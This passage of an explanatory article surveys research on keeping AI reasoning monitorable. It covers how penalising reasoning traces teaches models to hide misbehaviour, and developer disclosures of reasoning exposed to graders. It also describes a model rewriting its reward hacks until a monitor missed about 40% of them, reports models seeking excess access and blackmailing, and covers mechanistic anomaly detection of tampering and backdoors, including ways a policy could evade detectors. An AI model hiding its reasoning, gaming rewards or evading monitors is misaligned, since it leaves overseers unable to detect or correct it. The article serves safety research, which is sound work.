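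Suppose a summary mentions the leak 80% of the time when the trace mentions it, and 10% of the time when the trace does not. If each mention in a summary lowers the reward by 1, attempts whose traces mention the leak lose 0.8 on average, and attempts whose traces omit it lose 0.1. The average reward is 0.7 higher when the trace omits the leak, so training makes such traces more common even though the judge never reads them.

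Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. With reward targeting, the penalty applies only to the answer's tokens, and the trace's tokens are trained on the task reward alone. The A in the formula's first term is then calculated without the penalty, so the advantage of 0.7 for silent traces disappears. The other remedy, Mind & Face, uses one network to write the trace and another to write the answer, so training on answers does not change the weights that produce the reasoning. Each remedy leaves the other route open, because reward targeting still trains shared weights, and a separate reasoning network would still learn to write silent traces if its own reward included the penalty.

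The researchers judged these methods on how well the models did their tasks and how much their reasoning traces still revealed. They gave a better combination of the two than ordinary training did.

Estimates of how much spillover occurs in commercial models are largely guesswork. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's do. It also suspects that spillover is an important reason, because Anthropic's models do not sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer.

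### What developers disclose

In its April update, Anthropic said that it does not train against any detector that reads reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. First, filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the earlier models' transcripts used as training data. Second, a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were limited to office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

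Redwood Research counts this as the last of three incidents. Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to its graders, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. A separate error then exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

Further checks found more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes these estimates from Anthropic's August 2026 report.

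| Model | Episodes trained on with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, perhaps because it covers only episodes the model later learned from. thezvi treats all the figures as lower bounds, and the company acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were closed. In April, the company was unsure whether the exposure had mattered. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the exposure had made Mythos Preview's traces substantially less useful. Its evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without giving itself away.

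Redwood Research argues that the larger error was easy to find. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 misses all of them about once in 4,000 tries. A sample of that size would miss the earlier error, which affected under 0.01% of episodes, more than 99% of the time. For leaks that small, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test in which engineers change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and check whether the reward changes.

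Training pressure on one model's reasoning can also affect its successors. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and that chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The company considers this the main indirect pressure that it knows of on Mythos Preview's reasoning traces.

OpenAI appears to have protected its reasoning traces better, according to Redwood Research, which notes that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to say they intend to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of detectors, from activation probes to investigator agents, and has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide or evade.

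But leaving the trace out of the reward may not keep it monitorable indefinitely. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models perform without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI treats both measures as imperfect indicators, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

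### Whether to leave the trace alone

The argument against penalising reasoning is that a trace is more useful as evidence than as a training target. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the opportunity to read models' reasoning fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Redwood Research is firmer, warning that training against the trace substantially reduces its value and that developers may then trust safety assessments that no longer mean much. After such training, a hack that would have looked deliberate can look accidental.

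An exercise by Anthropic gives some idea of how much worse a detector performs when a model can optimise against it. The company took records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to attract less suspicion. After one attempt each, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still registered as a severe issue. In a second version, the model got up to ten rounds of five attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then dropped below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically harsh because the company does not train against this monitor, but that reason holds only as long as the policy is followed without error.

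The argument against abstaining is that it can leave a known fault in place. Rogero points out that a hack that succeeds during training becomes more likely afterwards. If a trace reveals the hack and nobody acts on it, the next update strengthens it. Wong and colleagues concluded that better-designed penalties can suppress hacking, although their models produced no written reasoning that the penalties could have degraded.

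Developers can act on what a trace reveals without putting it in the reward. Anthropic says the right response to a detected hack is usually to fix the faulty task or reward. After Mythos Preview misbehaved in early internal use, the company added training tasks that penalised actions such as seeking more access than the job required. These tasks gave no reward for completing the job, so the model could not earn more by misbehaving in a subtler way. Such repairs are slow, and those for a tendency to blackmail took several months. The company has also deliberately left some problems alone, including unprompted whistleblowing, because it has not done enough work to understand their causes. Rogero doubts that developers can close every loophole in advance, particularly as models become better at finding them.

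A different objection to abstaining is that developers could reward a model for being open. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) puts a judge of the reasoning directly into the reward. The researchers add a cue to a task to push the model towards a particular answer. The model gets 4 points if it gives that answer and its trace cites the cue as a reason, loses 2 if it does only one of these, and gets 0 if it does neither. A model that follows the cue and admits it with probability q gets 6q − 2 on average, so admitting it more often always raises its average reward. But following the cue also scores higher than resisting it once q exceeds a third. If the cue were a leaked answer, this reward by itself would teach the model to cheat and admit it.

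Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train a model to increase the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, without judging the content of the reasoning. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a model hacks half the time and its trace always shows when, the trace carries log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about whether it hacked. If the trace reads the same either way, it carries none. In three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, this training restored most or all of the monitor's lost performance. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning was intact. Anwar and colleagues want developers to add this stage to training while continuing to shield the trace from direct pressure.

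A model could in principle satisfy the mutual information objective with a trace that predicts its behaviour perfectly but that nobody can read, because a private code can carry as much mutual information as plain English. In Anwar and colleagues' tests on undegraded models, judges rated the traces easier to monitor after training, which is evidence that this didn't happen there.

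## Detectors of unusual internal mechanisms

A model can leave its reasons out of its reasoning trace, but it still has to compute its answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines that computation. It flags an output, even one that looks normal, if the model produced it for different reasons than those behind its outputs on trusted data. The warehouse robot's first detector could not tell pushing through from careful driving. A detector that examined the robot's network might detect that a person in the aisle no longer made the robot brake.

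Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows about a situation that people can't check.

### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault monitored by several cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show if a proposed security plan is carried out, and people choose a plan whose predicted pictures show the diamond in place. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others tamper with the cameras and have predicted pictures that look just as good.

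The two kinds of plan produce the same pictures for different reasons. Normally the picture stays the same because the cameras keep receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The reasons would differ even if the replica matched every atom, because a diamond normally persists when small disturbances don't change it, whereas a theft is a huge disturbance engineered to leave everything looking the same. ARC suggests it may be impossible to steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

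The formal setup consists of a function f, a set of trusted inputs on which f is assumed to behave normally, and a new, untrusted input x*. For example, f could be the model combined with a check on whether its predicted pictures show a diamond. The detector has to estimate how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on the trusted inputs comes from the same causes that make f vary on those inputs. An ordinary anomaly detector would instead score how unusual x* is, but unusual inputs don't always get unusual processing, or vice versa.

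To turn this into an algorithm, someone has to define what counts as a reason. ARC gives a rule for the simplest case, where the reasons don't overlap, so their probabilities add up. Suppose the diamond appears on camera in the trusted data because nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), because a guard stopped a thief (9.95%), or because of tampering that nobody noticed (0.05%). The designers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that bad ones account for at most 0.1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases could therefore be the full set of good ones. Only two sets qualify, the first two reasons and all three. The detector flags a new case if at least one of these sets leaves out its reason, so it flags tampering but not cases where a guard stopped a thief.

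The detector would also flag an honest defence that was as rare as the tampering, or that never occurred in the trusted data. Flagging harmless novelty is a common problem with anomaly detectors, and ARC considers it severe because people want an AI system partly for solutions they haven't seen before.

Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, described a possible remedy in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Under it, the diamond must appear on camera for the normal reason but may be in the vault for any reason. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and each registers a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would register one in a quarter of cases, but they both do so in half because a real diamond sets off both. An explanation of the trusted data needs that common cause but can leave out the rare case where both sensors malfunction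 at once. If a plan disturbs each sensor separately, the explanation doesn't account for their agreement, so the detector flags the plan. It would pass a plan that uses a new defence to keep the diamond in place.

None of this is a working algorithm for large networks. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), a research agenda by Erik Jenner, notes that no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism exists. ARC has been trying to base one on a theory of explanations. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC currently aims to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling would. Other researchers have proceeded without a definition, using statistical outliers in a network's activations as a proxy.

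### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the most thorough test of the stand-in in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The rule gives the right answer only some of the time. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science, sentiment and a few other subjects.

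With only two names, a detector could succeed by recognising the word "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test data contained hard questions with 12 other names of each type. On most tasks where the researchers compared the two versions, the extra names made detection harder, often much harder.

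The detectors used many features. Some used the activations, either directly or after another network had re-encoded them. Others used estimates of how much the answer would change if the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, were replaced by its average. Most of the scores were standard, such as the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.

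In the online setting, the detector had only trusted data, as it would when trying to catch a new kind of misbehaviour the first time it occurs. In the offline setting, it also had the unlabelled test data. The best offline score, quantum entropy, is based on directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. Developers who train a policy are in the offline setting, because they have all of its outputs and lack only the labels.

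The table gives AUROCs. The online columns average over the detectors, and the offline columns are for quantum entropy.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 91.9% | 100% | 89.8% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 87.8% | 100% | 89.0% | 100% |
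| Squaring | 96.2% | not reported | 97.1% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 100% | 49.4% | 53.8% |
| Hemispheres of cities | 80.4% | 100% | 52.4% | 62.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 73.6% | 81.4% | 52.9% | 57.1% |
| Sentiment | 48.8% | 97.5% | 52.8% | 78.9% |
| Science questions | 52.4% | 63.7% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but inconsistently on other tasks, and none worked for every model and task. On Llama, the average online detector performed close to chance on every non-arithmetic task.

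Some of those failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the science, hemisphere and implication tasks, so there was little to detect. It did learn to on city populations, but the correct answer happened to be "true" for all the trusted questions and "false" for all the Alice questions in the test, which could cause errors in any detector. The clearest failure is on sentiment, where Llama did behave differently for Bob but even the best online detector reached only 74.1%.

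EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose worked, concluded from the Llama runs that a model can apparently develop significant anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it. Llama was less quirky than Mistral but still clearly quirky overall. The group gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. Llama also did better than Mistral on the tasks themselves, but two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve.

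The detectors' successes also need careful interpretation. Mistral never properly learned the Bob behaviour on modular addition, yet the detectors still separated the two characters, so they must have been responding to something about the prompts other than a faulty rule at work. Quantum entropy on Mistral was also nearly as accurate when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (92.6%) as when they disagreed (96.4%). A detector of unusual mechanisms should produce this result, but a detector that only recognised the characters' names would produce it too.

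### If the score becomes a training signal

The hope is that a policy could lower a mechanistic anomaly score only by returning to normal reasons for its behavior. Rewording a lie would not lower the score, because the reason for telling it would be the same. If the score really measured reasons, every way of lowering it would be an improvement, except giving up good new ideas. ARC's proposal already puts some pressure on the detector, since people would choose among plans partly by whether they pass the detector's check. Christiano also suggested shutting down a flagged system and retraining it on the flagged case, which amounts to slow training against the detector.

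In the diamond example, however, the detector reads a predictor that stays fixed while people search for plans. A plan can change what the predictor computes but not how. By contrast, training a policy on a score of its own internals can also change the features that the detector reads. Wong and colleagues saw such representation drift when they penalised a probe's score.

Results from the quirky models suggest that a policy might have to change very little to evade a detector. EleutherAI measured the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. This ratio explained most of the variation in how well the Mahalanobis detector worked. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. A penalty based on the detector's score would therefore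 reward any update that moved the two averages together, even one that left every answer to Bob unchanged.

A second detector held out of training might also miss a policy that has learned to evade the first. On the quirky models, the success of one activation-based detector correlated with that of another at 0.97 and 0.99. The correlation with a detector based on attention heads was only 0.60, so the attention-based detector would be a better held-out check, although it was weaker overall.

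*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects anomalies using a model's losses instead of its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on a new output and on a set of trusted examples. If two cases depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses rise and fall together. The method flags the new output as anomalous if its loss changes have a low average correlation with those of the trusted examples.

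Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. One model answered normally unless a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. On this model, four activation-based detectors had AUROCs between 45% and 76%, and the new method had an AUROC of 98.2%. For another model, the training that installed the backdoor also penalised differences between the activations for triggered and ordinary prompts. The backdoor still worked every time in testing. The activation-based detectors' AUROCs ranged from 36.5% to 91.0% on this second model, and the new method's was 100%.

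That second model is good evidence that a network can keep a behaviour while training reshapes the activations that would reveal it. It is less clear how much the penalty contributed, because most of the activation-based detectors did even worse on the software-engineer backdoor, which had no such penalty. The new method scored perfectly, but the penalty targeted something other than that method's own score. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a backdoor must not disturb normal performance, so it ends up in weights that ordinary outputs hardly depend on. Training against their score would instead reward bad behaviour that relies on the same weights as good behaviour. Perhaps a network couldn't learn that without damaging its ordinary work, but nobody has tried it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs repeated passes through the model and gradient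 calculations.

### Primes and their impostors

A better detector might not exist, even in principle. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then for any whole number a, dividing aⁿ by n leaves the same remainder as dividing a by n. Most non-prime numbers fail this test quickly. For example, 15 fails with a = 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ (32,768) by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

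A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore produce the same test result by different mechanisms.

Carmichael numbers are so rare that the test is nearly perfect on random numbers. But a search for a number above 3 that passes the test and is divisible by 3 can return only a Carmichael number, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. The first it finds is 561. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors that show happy people, primes to people who are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampered sensors. A search for actions that meet a difficult goal and keep the sensors looking good may find tampering for the same reason.

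Mathematicians have fast tests that tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but they found them only in the 1970s, and nothing in the older Fermat test shows how to construct the newer ones. An AI system might likewise learn a predictor that works by two mechanisms that no one, including the system, can efficiently tell apart. The features would then contain all the information needed to separate them, as the digits of the Carmichael number 561 do, but no practical detector could use it. Neither more trusted data nor better tools for reading the network would help.

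Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently. He still put the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Such a claim is demanding because it would have to hold for every possible computation. An exception in theory would not prove that the problem arises in practice. ARC suggests making sensors so hard to fool that a system could tamper with them only by deliberately trying. A system that deliberately tampers may itself have to distinguish tampering from honest success, and a detector might be able to use that same computation.

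### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on a mechanistic anomaly score of its own internals. In 2024, Jenner's agenda listed as an open question whether a policy trained this way would stop tampering with measurements or just learn to evade the detector.

The nearest result is from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained a reward model to compress each answer into a small set of features that keep mainly what matters to human preferences. In those features, answers that hacked the reward stood out from the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. They then reduced each answer's reward by its Mahalanobis distance from those earlier answers. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama 2 chatbot to one trained without the penalty in 39.2% of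 comparisons, preferred the unpenalised one in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties. On ordinary requests for help the gap was small, 28.2% to 24.2%. The penalised chatbot also beat one trained with a KL penalty, and by much more on requests for help.

Miao and colleagues report that few of the policy's answers were outliers by the end, but this is weak evidence because the penalty targeted that measure. GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence, although GPT-4 checked for known hacks such as excessive caution and repetition. More importantly, the features came from a fixed reward model that read the finished answer, so two policies that wrote the same answer for different reasons would get the same score. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking.

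*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward model's internals. Its auditor is a misbehaviour detector because it learns to recognise exploits that another policy finds.

A direct test could use Mistral on the hemisphere task, where the model learned Bob's behaviour and the offline detector separated it perfectly from Alice's. Researchers would reward the model for Bob's answers and subtract the anomaly score from the reward. If the score fell while the model kept using Bob's rule, they could train a new classifier on labelled activations to check whether Alice and Bob were still separable. If they were, refitting the detector during training might be enough to restore its performance.

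That test would leave out the most important part of the hope, that the policy has a normal way to succeed. ARC describes a toy world that could offer one. A diamond rests on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, and a robot can push rocks around before a robber arrives. The robot can trap the robber or arrange objects so that the sensors register a diamond after the theft. Researchers would know where the diamond was at every step, so they could compare the rate of real thefts with and without the penalty. They could also leave one good way of trapping the robber out of the trusted data and check whether the penalised robot ever used it.
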